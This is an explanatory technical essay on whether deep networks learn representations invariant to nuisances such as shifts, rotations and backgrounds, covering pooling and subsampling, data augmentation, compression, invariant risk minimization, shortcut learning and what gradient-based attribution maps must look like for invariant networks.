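# Whether deep networks form representations that stay fixed when meaning does, and what explanation methods can show about it

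## What it means for a network to keep an object the same

Invariant object recognition is the ability to identify an object across the many different images it can produce. People easily recognize a cow whether it moves across the frame, turns away from the camera, stands in evening light or appears on a beach instead of a meadow, although each of these changes alters most of the pixels in the photograph. A single object can produce an infinite number of images on the retina, as DiCarlo and Cox observed in *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007), so in effect nobody receives the same image of it twice.

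Deep neural networks, the programs behind most automatic image recognition, often give the right label under such changes too. But the right label doesn't show how the network reached it. Something inside the network may have stayed the same, as the cow did. The network may instead have reached "cow" through different computations each time, or it may have responded to the grass rather than the cow.

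### Basic terms

Each layer of a deep network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes on a new list. The first list holds the pixel values and the last holds a score for every possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels of a large set of examples. An image's representation at a given layer is the list of numbers that the layer produces for it. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) uses Φ for the early layers, which turn an image x into a representation z = Φ(x), and Ψ for the remaining layers, which turn z into the output f(x) = Ψ(Φ(x)). Many images share one z, and they differ only in properties that do not affect z.

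A nuisance is anything in the input that can vary without affecting the right answer, such as lighting or camera position. A semantic-preserving change alters the input without changing what it means for the task. Examples include shifting an image, replacing its background, or, for a language model, paraphrasing the text.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a variable n as a nuisance for the task y if I(y; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the cows on a farm graze on grass and the horses stand on sand, the ground carries information about the animal, so it is not a nuisance in photographs from that farm. It becomes one only when photographs from elsewhere break the link. Because nuisances depend on where the data come from, we also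 need the term *environment*, meaning a setting that supplies data with its own typical nuisances, such as one hospital or one camera site.

Now write g for a change, such as a shift by one pixel, and gx for the changed image. A function f is invariant to g if

f(gx) = f(x),

and equivariant if

f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is the matching change of the output. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, illustrate both with a cat that moves one pixel to the right. The probability of "cat" should not change (invariance). A segmentation mask, which marks the pixels belonging to the cat, should move one pixel to the right as well (equivariance).

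One network can have both properties. Take an image of four pixels, 0 1 0 0, and shift it to 0 0 1 0. A layer that doubles every pixel gives 0 2 0 0 and then 0 0 2 0, so its output moves with the input. If the next layer keeps only the largest number, it gives 2 both times. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) describes the usual image classifier as shift-equivariant convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position, followed by global pooling, which merges all positions into one. Pooling over small neighbourhoods does not guarantee invariance. If a layer keeps the larger number of each pair of pixels, the original image gives 1 0 and the shifted one gives 0 1. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) makes the same point about the pooling steps in standard networks.

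Exact equality is a demanding standard outside such toy cases. Research on the brain often prefers the word "tolerant", which allows for degrees, and *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* uses it for that reason. Some changes are also easier to treat mathematically than others. Shifts and rotations can combine and cancel one another, so they form what mathematicians call a group, but replacing a meadow background with a beach has no such structure. Work on backgrounds has therefore stayed more informal, as Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues note in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022).

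### Answer, representation and evidence

Calling a network "invariant" can mean at least three things: its answer stays the same, its representation stays the same, or its evidence stays the same, meaning that the answer still depends on the same parts of the object.

A cow classifier could have a last hidden layer with only two units, one that responds to grass and one that responds to a cow's head, and compute its score for "cow" as their sum. A cow in a meadow with its head behind a trough produces (1, 0). The same cow on a beach, facing the camera, produces (0, 1). The score is 1 in both cases, so the output is invariant even though the representation has changed completely and the evidence has moved from the grass to the head.

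Kvinge and colleagues prove the general version. They split a network into a feature extractor f₁ and a classifier f₂ that reads the features. If f₁ is invariant, the whole network must be too, because f₂ receives identical numbers. But the whole can be invariant even if neither part is, so an invariant answer doesn't imply an invariant representation. Trained networks can withstand geometric changes when their inner activity isn't invariant, though *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) leaves the mechanism open.

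An invariant late layer does not guarantee constant evidence. In the two-unit network, the final sum is itself a representation, one layer further on, and it stays at 1 while its source changes. A claim about "the representation" therefore means little until someone names the layer. The evidence can also stay constant while a layer changes. A layer that maps the positions of the cow's head and legs will change whenever the cow moves, but the answer may depend on the head and legs throughout.

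*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) separates four claims about a neural response: that it carries information about a feature (sensitivity), that little else makes it vary (specificity), that other features leave it unchanged (invariance), and that later processing uses it (functionality). Functionality is easy to forget with artificial networks, where a layer may hold plenty of information that never reaches the output.

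### Selectivity and the purpose at hand

Invariance is useful only with selectivity, the ability to tell different objects apart. A network that labels every image "cow" is invariant to everything but has no selectivity.

Kvinge and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights can be more invariant than networks with learned or built-in invariance. They measure how far an image's features spread as it rotates, then divide by the average distance between the features of different images, so that a network doesn't score as more invariant just because it squeezes all images into a small region. They also caution that apparent invariance on images from a completely different domain could be insensitivity instead.

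Achille and Soatto build selectivity into their account of a good representation z by requiring it to be sufficient, I(z; y) = I(x; y), as well as invariant, I(z; n) = 0. A sufficient z keeps all the information that the image x contains about the label y. This rules out a constant z, which is invariant but carries no information about the label.

Which changes should leave the answer unchanged depends on the task. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, which would give the wrong answer when sorting handwritten digits into odd and even. For that task, *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (2018) advises against invariance to rotations near 180 degrees. Kvinge and colleagues used only the digits 0 to 8 in their rotation experiments. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) notes that a 1 turned on its side becomes the Chinese character for "one".

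Even in this textbook case, a network can usually tell a rotated 6 from a 9. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) reports 98.9% accuracy on digits, including 9s, that were randomly rotated but kept their original labels. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of such a set, so a network that could not tell them apart would reach only about 90%. Handwritten 6s and 9s must therefore differ in more than orientation. Whether a rotated 6 counts as a 9 then depends on whether the label records what the writer meant or what a reader would see. The paper also includes a task where the network must report how far a face has been turned. A network with built-in rotation invariance fails this task because the rotation is the answer.

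### Two hypotheses about what networks learn

On one view, recognition works by abstraction, with successive layers separating an object's category from irrelevant variation such as pose. DiCarlo and Cox describe the geometry of this process in the primate brain. In a space with one axis per neuron, each image is a point. As a face turns, its point moves along a curved surface, the face's manifold. A second face has its own manifold. In the retina's space, which has about a million axes, the two manifolds lie together like crumpled sheets of paper. They do not cross, so the information that distinguishes the faces is present, but no flat plane can separate them. In their account, the visual system untangles the manifolds in successive steps until a flat plane can separate them.

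In monkeys, simple linear classifiers could read an object's category from about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, despite changes in the object's position and size. The same classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size from V1, an early stage.

DiCarlo and Cox argue that the brain flattens object manifolds and lines them up, so that identity can be read off with one plane and pose with another. Collapsing each manifold to a single point would also untangle them, but it would destroy all information about pose and position. Flattening requires single neurons to have only limited tolerance to nuisances such as pose and position, which matches what real neurons show. Achille and Soatto propose the stricter idea that nuisances drop out along the way, and they derive conditions under which the last layer of a network is the least sensitive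 to them.

Researchers have studied both versions in artificial networks. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, analysed GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and found that it reshapes object manifolds so that a linear classifier can separate more of them. In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the process "transformational abstraction", in which a network converts images into formats that are increasingly tolerant of nuisance variation. Buckner's criterion requires only that a cat seen from the front end up closer to a cat seen from behind than to a dog seen from the front, even though the two front views have more similar pixels. Perfect invariance would be the wrong standard for chairs and cats, which have no feature that every member shares.

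We can measure how closely a trained network meets this standard by comparing directions in its representations. If the step from "square" to "circle" points the same way for red shapes as for blue ones, the network represents shape independently of colour. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that in realistic settings these directions seldom agree perfectly, and their agreement does not always grow steadily.

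The rival view is that networks learn whatever is enough to get the right answer in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Such a rule typically relies on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in other environments.

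"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the toy example of a network trained to sort stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the training data equally well: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data shows that shape is the intended rule, and the paper concedes that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

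The same pattern appears outside the toy example. Classifiers that recognise cows on grass fail on cows in unexpected places. A pneumonia detector learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions. A language model classifying arguments beat chance by responding to the word "not". Geirhos and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which rewards any feature that separates the labels and provides no pressure to learn others once one is good enough. They therefore recommend attributing a network's success to shortcuts wherever shortcuts adequately explain it, though they do not deny that networks can acquire higher abilities.

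The two hypotheses are partly compatible. A network could discard nuisances layer by layer and end up with an invariant representation of grass. Its answer would not change when the cow turned, so a test that only turned the cow would count in favour of abstraction. The theory allows this, because on a farm where only cows stand on grass, the grass is informative and a sufficient representation may keep it. Telling the hypotheses apart requires varying the object and the cue independently. Pohl and colleagues make the same argument with apples. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones are not, a neural response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Including a variety that stays green when ripe would separate the two.

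### Attribution, and what it might add

Independent variation is not always possible, because there may be no photographs of cows on beaches, or nobody may have thought of the cue that matters. Feature attribution is an alternative that aims to identify which parts of an input were most responsible for an output, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) puts it. It returns an attribution map, which gives a score to each pixel in an image or each word in a text.

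Some methods work from the network's internal calculations:

- **Gradient.** The score of a pixel is the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, which says how much the output would change if the pixel changed very slightly. It describes the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image.
- **Input times gradient.** This multiplies the slope by the pixel's value. In a purely linear network the result is exactly what the pixel adds to the output, but a pixel with value zero always scores zero.
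- **Integrated gradients.** The user chooses a baseline x′, often a black image, and the method averages the slope along the straight path from x′ to x, then multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This helps where the output has levelled off and the slope at x itself is close to zero, a problem that *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) describes as saturation.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Starting from the output score, LRP redistributes it backwards through the layers by fixed rules until it reaches the pixels.
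- **Grad-CAM.** This method uses the last convolutional layer, whose units form a set of small maps of the image. It weights each map by its influence on the chosen label, adds them up, keeps the positive part and stretches the coarse result to the size of the photograph.

Perturbation methods cover or alter parts of the image and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the network's internals. For example, according to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), RISE combines the outputs for many randomly masked copies, while LIME fits a simple substitute model to such copies. The drawback is that a cow with a grey square over its head resembles nothing in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) raises this problem for all perturbation methods.

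The choice of baseline affects what integrated gradients can show about invariance. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the method assigns no credit to a cow's black patches, however the network uses them. Attribution methods are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that any method satisfying three common axioms equals input times gradient plus a remainder, which vanishes when the network is linear. Two such maps may therefore agree because their methods share this mathematics.

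An explanation map could reveal a difference between networks that a test of their answers misses. For example, two networks might correctly label every photograph of a cow in a meadow, one by relying on the cow's head and the other on the grass. A faithful map, meaning one that shows what drives the output, would highlight the head for the first network and the grass for the second, so we could tell them apart without testing them on photographs of cows on a beach. A map could also show whether the evidence moves with the cow across the frame. Crabbé and van der Schaar's reasoning implies that it must if the network is exactly invariant to shifts.

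All of this depends on the maps being faithful, and there is reason for doubt. *Feature salience* (2026) finds that a feature's salience drives the maps more than its usefulness for the task does. Even a faithful map can locate the evidence correctly without revealing which property of the object the network used. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant". A map for that label could cover the animal's body exactly, and so could a map from a network that goes by shape.

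## Theory: where invariance could come from

A designer can build an invariance into a network's architecture, or the network can learn it from training on altered images. A network that keeps little information about its input may lose the nuisances along with other information. Training on data from several environments may help a network separate stable cues from unstable ones. Researchers have proved results about all four routes, usually under conditions that a real image classifier only partly meets.

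### Architecture

The best understood case is convolution followed by global pooling. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give a one-line proof. Let r(u) be the response of a feature detector at position u. If shifting the image shifts all the responses by the same distance, the sum Σ r(u) contains the same numbers in a different order, so it does not change. This holds for any image, including images unlike anything in the training set.

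The proof requires the network to evaluate its detectors at every position. Most networks subsample several times to save computation, for example by keeping only every second position (a "stride" of two). Suppose a detector fires only when a cow's eye is exactly at the centre of its window. With a stride of two, it may fire when the eye is on an even pixel but not when it is on an odd one. The global sum then drops from 1 to 0 when the cow moves by one pixel.

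Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, uses the circular signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 as an example. Taking the larger of two neighbours at every position gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, and keeping every second number leaves 0 1 0 1. If we shift the input by one place, the result is 1 1 1 1. The averages are 0.5 and 1, so global average pooling no longer gives the same output after the shift. A shift of two places would have left the average unchanged, because invariance still holds for shifts that are multiples of the stride. Each further halving of the signal's resolution doubles the shift required. Azulay and Weiss report a combined subsampling factor of 60 for one large classifier, InceptionResNetV2, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts.

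A flattened last layer breaks invariance even without subsampling, because it has a separate weight for each position. With weights (2, 5, 1, 0), the responses (0, 1, 0, 0) give a score of 5, and the shifted responses (0, 0, 1, 0) give a score of 1. Training could make the weights equal, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

Zhang's fix is to blur the responses before subsampling. In the example, this gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 for the original signal and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the shifted one, so both average 0.75. But the next nonlinear step can make the averages differ again. In a counterexample from Azulay and Weiss, blurring and subsampling a single spike gives either 0 4 4 0 or 1 6 1 0, depending on the spike's position. Both sum to 8, but a unit with a threshold of 5 responds only to the second. Whether blurring works in a given network therefore depends on its learned weights.

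Shift invariance can be restored exactly. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes comparing all possible subsampled versions and keeping the one with the largest overall magnitude. For Zhang's signal the candidates are 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1, and the method keeps the second however the input shifts. A designer can also leave out subsampling. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) reports that a small network without subsampling, using global average pooling, never changed its prediction when an object moved within the frame. Leaving out subsampling requires more computation, and global averaging discards a lot of information, which can hurt accuracy.

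Designers can build in rotation invariance in a similar way. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an ordinary network must learn edge detectors at many orientations, while a rotation-invariant one needs to learn only one. But the designer has to know the transformation in advance, and nobody has a layout of filters for "the same cow on a different beach". Built-in invariance also doesn't select the right evidence, since after global pooling a grass detector is just as shift-invariant as a detector for cows' heads.

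### Averaging and augmentation

We can also turn any predictor f into an invariant one by averaging its outputs over a finite group G of transformations:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), with g running through G.

If we replace x by hx, where h is another member of the group, the sum contains the same terms in a different order. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply the same averaging to explanations.

Averaging often improves predictions as well. For a convex loss ℓ, Jensen's inequality gives

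ℓ(f̄(x), y) ≤ (1/|G|) Σ ℓ(f(gx), y).

For example, suppose a network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.5 for its mirror image. Its log losses are about 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. Averaging the two predictions gives a probability of 0.7 for both images, and a loss of 0.36.

The comparison is with the original network's mean loss over all the transformed copies, which must all have the same correct label. If mirror images never occurred in practice, the original network's loss would be 0.11 and averaging would increase it. The guarantee about expected loss therefore requires all versions of an image to be equally likely in the data. Averaging also doesn't change the network's internal computation, so f may still use the cow's head in one copy and the grass in another.

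Data augmentation trains the network on randomly transformed copies of its images, each with its original label, which produces the kind of data the guarantee requires. On augmented data, the group average of any predictor does at least as well as the predictor. If the network can represent that average, at least one of the best solutions is therefore invariant.

That applies to the best solutions, and a particular trained network may not be one of them. Training may end at a different solution, and a single network of the same size may not be able to compute the average of a network's outputs. Even a perfect training loss constrains the network only on the training images and their copies. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) describes augmentation as changing the data distribution rather than the model.

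Azulay and Weiss argue that augmentation fails to make image classifiers invariant to small shifts because a network can reach zero training error with a function that is invariant only around its training images. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face. A network can learn to tolerate small shifts of such close-ups without learning anything about a distant terrier near the edge of the frame. Azulay and Weiss found that networks were least sensitive to one-pixel shifts in the images that most resembled the training set.

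Exact results exist for simpler models. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) proves that augmentation and built-in invariance have the same global optima in deep networks without nonlinear steps, when the loss is squared error. The paper cautions that this generally does not hold for richer networks or other losses. *Data Augmentation* (2026) describes the theory of augmentation as limited compared with that of invariant models, and notes that earlier work had not examined whether augmenting with only some of the transformations can bring the full statistical benefit.

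### Extending a learned symmetry

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) tested whether networks carry a symmetry over from some classes to others, as a child who has seen toys from every side may recognise a wardrobe from an unfamiliar angle. They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles and withheld the upright pose of one digit, say the 5. They then trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. All three did well on new images of the digit and angle combinations they had trained on but much worse on upright 5s, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help.

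Their explanation treats the network as infinitely wide. Such a network behaves like a kernel machine, which labels a new input by its similarity to the training inputs, and the architecture fixes how similarity is measured. An upright 5 then gets the right label only if its similarity to the slightly rotated 5s in the training set outweighs its similarity to other digits. This happens when the classes are far apart and the sampled angles are close together, and accuracy did rise when Perin and Deny sampled more angles. The network doesn't benefit from the other nine digits keeping their identity as they turn. Real networks have finite width, and their measure of similarity changes during training, so the theory is an approximation, but it matched the behaviour of the trained networks in all the rotated-digit experiments.

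Perin and Deny also cite proofs that an ensemble of networks trained on perfectly augmented data becomes equivariant, even on inputs outside the training set. This result does not necessarily hold for any single network in the ensemble.

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, had more encouraging results. They trained a small Transformer, an architecture that compares all the elements of its input with one another, to classify objects given as sets of points in three dimensions. It learned invariance to shifts, rescalings and rotations from limited numbers of augmented copies. Combinations of these were harder to learn, and distortions that change angles were hardest. For the simple transformations, the invariance extended to larger changes than those in the training data, although this was most difficult for shifts.

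Santos-Escriche and colleagues also found a mechanism for rotation invariance. The Transformer's attention score for two points xᵢ and xⱼ has the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where training determines the matrix B. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the inner product of the points, which rotation doesn't affect. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1. After a quarter turn they become (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the inner product is still 1. The researchers prove that a weaker condition is enough, because attention depends only on the differences between a given point's scores. In a Transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the pattern of attention barely changed when they rotated new objects.

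The two studies are compatible because their setups differed. Santos-Escriche and colleagues transformed examples of every class, while Perin and Deny withheld a pose from one class. The Transformer also received coordinates, which can be rotated by multiplying them by a simple matrix. By contrast, when a cow turns away from the camera, its face disappears from view and its tail appears, so no fixed operation on the pixels of a photograph taken before the turn can produce the one taken after.

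### Compression

The routes so far need someone to choose the transformations. Achille and Soatto show how a network could lose its nuisances without anyone listing them. If z is a sufficient representation of the image x for the label y, and n is a nuisance, then

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

The network computes z from x alone, so z cannot hold more information about y and n together than it holds about x. Because y and n are independent, the information z holds about each separately adds up to no more than the information it holds about the pair. This gives I(z; y) + I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x), where I(z; y) = I(x; y) because z is sufficient for y.

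Suppose the label is one bit, cow or horse, and the photograph determines it. A sufficient representation z that holds three bits about the photograph can hold at most two about the lighting. If z holds exactly one bit, it can hold nothing about the lighting, the camera position or any other nuisance. Achille and Soatto therefore treat invariance to nuisances and minimality (keeping as little information as the task allows) as equivalent.

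Depth favours minimality, because each layer is computed only from the layer before it, so information about the image cannot increase from one layer to the next. Provided the last layer is still sufficient, its bound is at least as tight as any earlier layer's. Narrow layers and noise during training can reduce the information further. Without noise, however, a network may give every image its own z, even if those z's are very similar. I(z; x) then equals all the information in the image, and the bound rules out very little.

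A more serious problem is that compression can keep the wrong information. In the earlier farm example, with cows on grass and horses on sand, a representation that records only the ground is both sufficient and minimal, so perfect compression could keep this shortcut and discard everything about the animals themselves.

### From an invariant answer to an invariant representation

Kvinge and colleagues showed that a network can give an invariant answer without an invariant representation. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, describe conditions under which training would remove some of this freedom. Let h be the activity in a hidden layer and g the gradient of the loss with respect to that activity, up to sign. Their main condition, representation-gradient alignment, is

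E[hhᵀ] ∝ E[ggᵀ],

where E is an average over the training data. Roughly, the layer is most active in the directions where a small change would affect the loss most. Under this condition, they prove that if a small step in some direction has no first-order effect on the loss, the layer has no activity in that direction. The converse holds too.

The earlier two-unit cow classifier adds the responses of a grass unit and a head unit. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, so alignment would rule out any activity in that direction. Both units would always respond equally, so the network could not represent one cow as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), and two cows with the same score would have the same representation. But the evidence could still differ, because both units might respond to grass in one photograph and to the head in the other.

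Ziyin and colleagues derive alignment from a balance between noise and weight decay late in training. Noise in the updates spreads the activity out, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks it. Their proof assumes that the sizes of the activities and gradients stay close to their averages, that the layer's statistics have stopped changing and that training has reached a local minimum. These conditions are hard to satisfy together, since updates from small batches of data keep fluctuating. The theory also covers only fully connected layers.

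In the image classifier ResNet-18, the measured alignments exceeded 0.7 in the last two layers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a separate experiment without labels, convolutional layers were less aligned than fully connected ones. The theory therefore applies best near the output. It also defines relevance by the training loss, so it does not rule out networks that rely on shortcuts.

### Several environments

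A learner with photographs from only one farm cannot tell whether grass or the animal's shape is the reliable cue. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes using differences between environments to identify the reliable cue. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another, the link between cows and pasture varies, but their link to shape should stay the same.

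Invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds a representation Φ and a single classifier w that minimize total loss across the training environments, subject to w being the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment. The practical version replaces this strict requirement with a penalty that grows when rescaling the network's output would reduce the loss in some environment. Here "invariant" means that the relation between the representation and the label is stable across environments, not that f(gx) = f(x), so a cow's representation can change as the cow moves.

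Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so shape alone predicts the final label at most 75% of the time. Next they coloured each digit red or green to match its final label, with exceptions for 20% of digits in the first training environment and 10% in the second. In the test environment, 90% of the colours were exceptions, which reversed the link between colour and label.

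| Rule or training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal shape rule | 75% | 75% |
| Colour rule | 80% and 90% | 10% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training pools the two environments, and it favours colour because colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled data and shape only 75%. IRM's constraint excludes colour because a red digit has its usual label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is best for both. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in each. The network trained with IRM relied mostly on shape, though its drop in accuracy from 70.8% to 66.9% suggests that it still depended somewhat on colour.

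This success depends on the percentages. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. When 10% of the labels are flipped, and colour fails to match the label in 20% of examples in one training environment and 25% in the other, the practical version of IRM can fail to learn the invariant rule even with unlimited data.

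The number of training environments also matters. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the averages of dₑ others vary with the environment. If the image is a linear mixture of all these features, IRM recovers the ideal rule when the number of training environments, E, exceeds dₑ, apart from degenerate cases. When E ≤ dₑ, its best solution relies on the features whose averages vary.

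Two unstable features can combine into a cue that looks invariant across two environments. Suppose that for cows, grass and blue sky have average strengths of 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with equal spread. For the other animal, the averages have the opposite signs. The sum of the two features then averages 3 for cows in both environments. A third environment with averages of 1 and 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, since it would average 2 there. Photographs probably contain far more unstable features than there are labelled environments.

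For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal rule on almost all the training data, so it incurs almost no penalty. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary classifier, and if the unstable cues reverse there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. The result shows that the IRM objective does little to rule out this predictor, but not that training would find it.

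Theory shows that invariance is possible and that training sometimes favours it. But most of the guarantees depend on properties of the particular network and its data, such as how sharply its detectors respond or how much its layers discard, so researchers have to measure which invariances a trained network has.

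## Theory: what an invariant network's explanations must look like

Attribution maps could help with this measurement if invariance affected them in a recognizable way, and it does for the plain gradient map. If a network gives the same output for every image and its shifted copy, its gradient map must shift with the image, and the converse is nearly true. Both results follow from the chain rule, but they assume exact invariance, and most trained networks are at best approximately invariant.

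### The gradient map moves with the image

Write an image x as a column of pixel values, and a change g as a matrix that multiplies it. Suppose that f(gx) = f(x) for every x. The two sides are the same function of x, so they have the same slopes, and the chain rule gives

gᵀ∇f(gx) = ∇f(x).

Here ∇f is the gradient and gᵀ is the transpose of g. If g is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves the distances between images, then gᵀ undoes g. Multiplying both sides by g gives

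∇f(gx) = g∇f(x).

So the gradient map is equivariant, as Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove. Any matrix that only rearranges pixels is orthogonal, so the result covers mirror images, quarter turns, and shifts in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

For example, the value of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ doesn't change when the two pixels swap places, but the entries of its gradient map, (x₂, x₁), swap with them. The map is (5, 2) for the image (2, 5) and (2, 5) for the image (5, 2).

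The same function shows why g has to be orthogonal. Its output is also unchanged when the first pixel doubles and the second halves. This takes the image (1, 1) to (2, ½), and the gradient goes from (1, 1) to (½, 2). Applying the same change to the map would have given (2, ½), with the larger value on the other pixel. The function is exactly invariant to this change, but it would fail a test that requires the map to change in the same way as the image.

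The derivation uses only the network's output, so it holds whatever happens in the hidden layers. If the output is invariant, the gradient map is equivariant even when the inner representation is not invariant, as in the networks that Kvinge and colleagues describe. Equivariance also doesn't show that a network relies on the cow rather than the grass, since the map of a shift-invariant grass detector will move with the grass.

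### From the map back to the network

Now suppose that we know only that the gradient map is equivariant, ∇f(gx) = g∇f(x) for every x, with g orthogonal. Let d(x) = f(gx) − f(x) be the amount by which g changes the output. Its gradient is

∇d(x) = gᵀ∇f(gx) − ∇f(x) = gᵀg∇f(x) − ∇f(x) = 0.

So d has the same value c for every image. If g belongs to a finite group, applying it some number m of times restores the original image. For instance, an image 224 pixels wide returns to its starting position after 224 one-pixel shifts with wrap-around. Each application adds c to the output, so f(x) = f(x) + mc, and c must be zero. For changes that form a finite group, the gradient is therefore equivariant exactly when the output is invariant.

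The equivalence fails for brightness. *Representing and Learning Functions Invariant Under Crystallographic Groups* (2023) covers changes of the form x → Ax + b, where A is orthogonal and b is a fixed vector. If f is invariant, its gradient at the new point is A∇f(x), which does not depend on b. Brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, so A is the identity and an invariant network's gradient map should not change.

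But a network that outputs the mean brightness of n pixels passes the map test without being invariant. Its gradient is 1/n at every pixel of every image, so brightening an image by 0.1 leaves the map unchanged but raises the output by 0.1. The proof above fails at its last step here, because c is 0.1 and no number of brightenings restores the original image.

The gradient contains the missing information, but comparing maps before and after the change does not reveal it. The gradient's entries add up to the rate at which the output rises as the image brightens. This sum is 1 for the mean-brightness network and would be 0 for every image if the network were invariant. *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types* (2024) gives a general test of this kind for continuous changes such as rotations. It measures a network's equivariance from its inputs, outputs and gradients and the directions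 in which the group moves an image, without using transformed copies.

The converse also requires the gradient to be equivariant at every image, which no finite test can establish. But even at a single image, comparing gradients as well as outputs is more informative than comparing outputs alone. Equal outputs show only that d is zero at that image. If the gradients also match, d is flat there too, so the network must be close to invariant on very similar images.

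### Conditions for other explanation methods

Most attribution methods do more than take a gradient, and they need further conditions. Crabbé and van der Schaar work these out for attribution and for two other kinds of explanation. One scores training examples by their relevance to a prediction. The other trains a small classifier on a layer's activity to detect a concept, such as stripes.

| Explanation of an invariant network | What it should do | Sufficient condition |
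|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Move with the input | g is orthogonal |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Move with the input | g rearranges pixels and leaves the baseline unchanged |
| Replacing one pixel at a time by its baseline value | Move with the input | g rearranges pixels and leaves the baseline unchanged |
| Scoring training examples through the loss | Stay the same | None |
| Scoring training examples through a layer's activity | Stay the same | The layer is invariant |
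| Detecting concepts in a layer's activity | Stay the same | The layer is invariant |

The baseline condition rules out, for example, using a random photograph as the baseline when the transformations are shifts. A two-pixel case shows the problem. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ doesn't change when the pixels are swapped. With the baseline (0, 1), integrated gradients gives the image (3, 1) the scores (3, 0) and the swapped image (1, 3) the scores (1, 2). An equivariant map would swap the original scores, giving (0, 3). A uniformly black baseline avoids the problem because swapping or shifting its pixels doesn't change it.

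g has to rearrange pixels because input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. The function x₁² + x₂² is invariant to every rotation of the point (x₁, x₂), and its gradient rotates with the point. Input times gradient gives (2, 0) at the point (1, 0). After a rotation by 45 degrees it gives (1, 1), but rotating the original scores would give about (1.41, 1.41). No map could both rotate with the point and keep the sum this function requires, since the scores must always add up to 2 and the rotated scores add up to 2.83.

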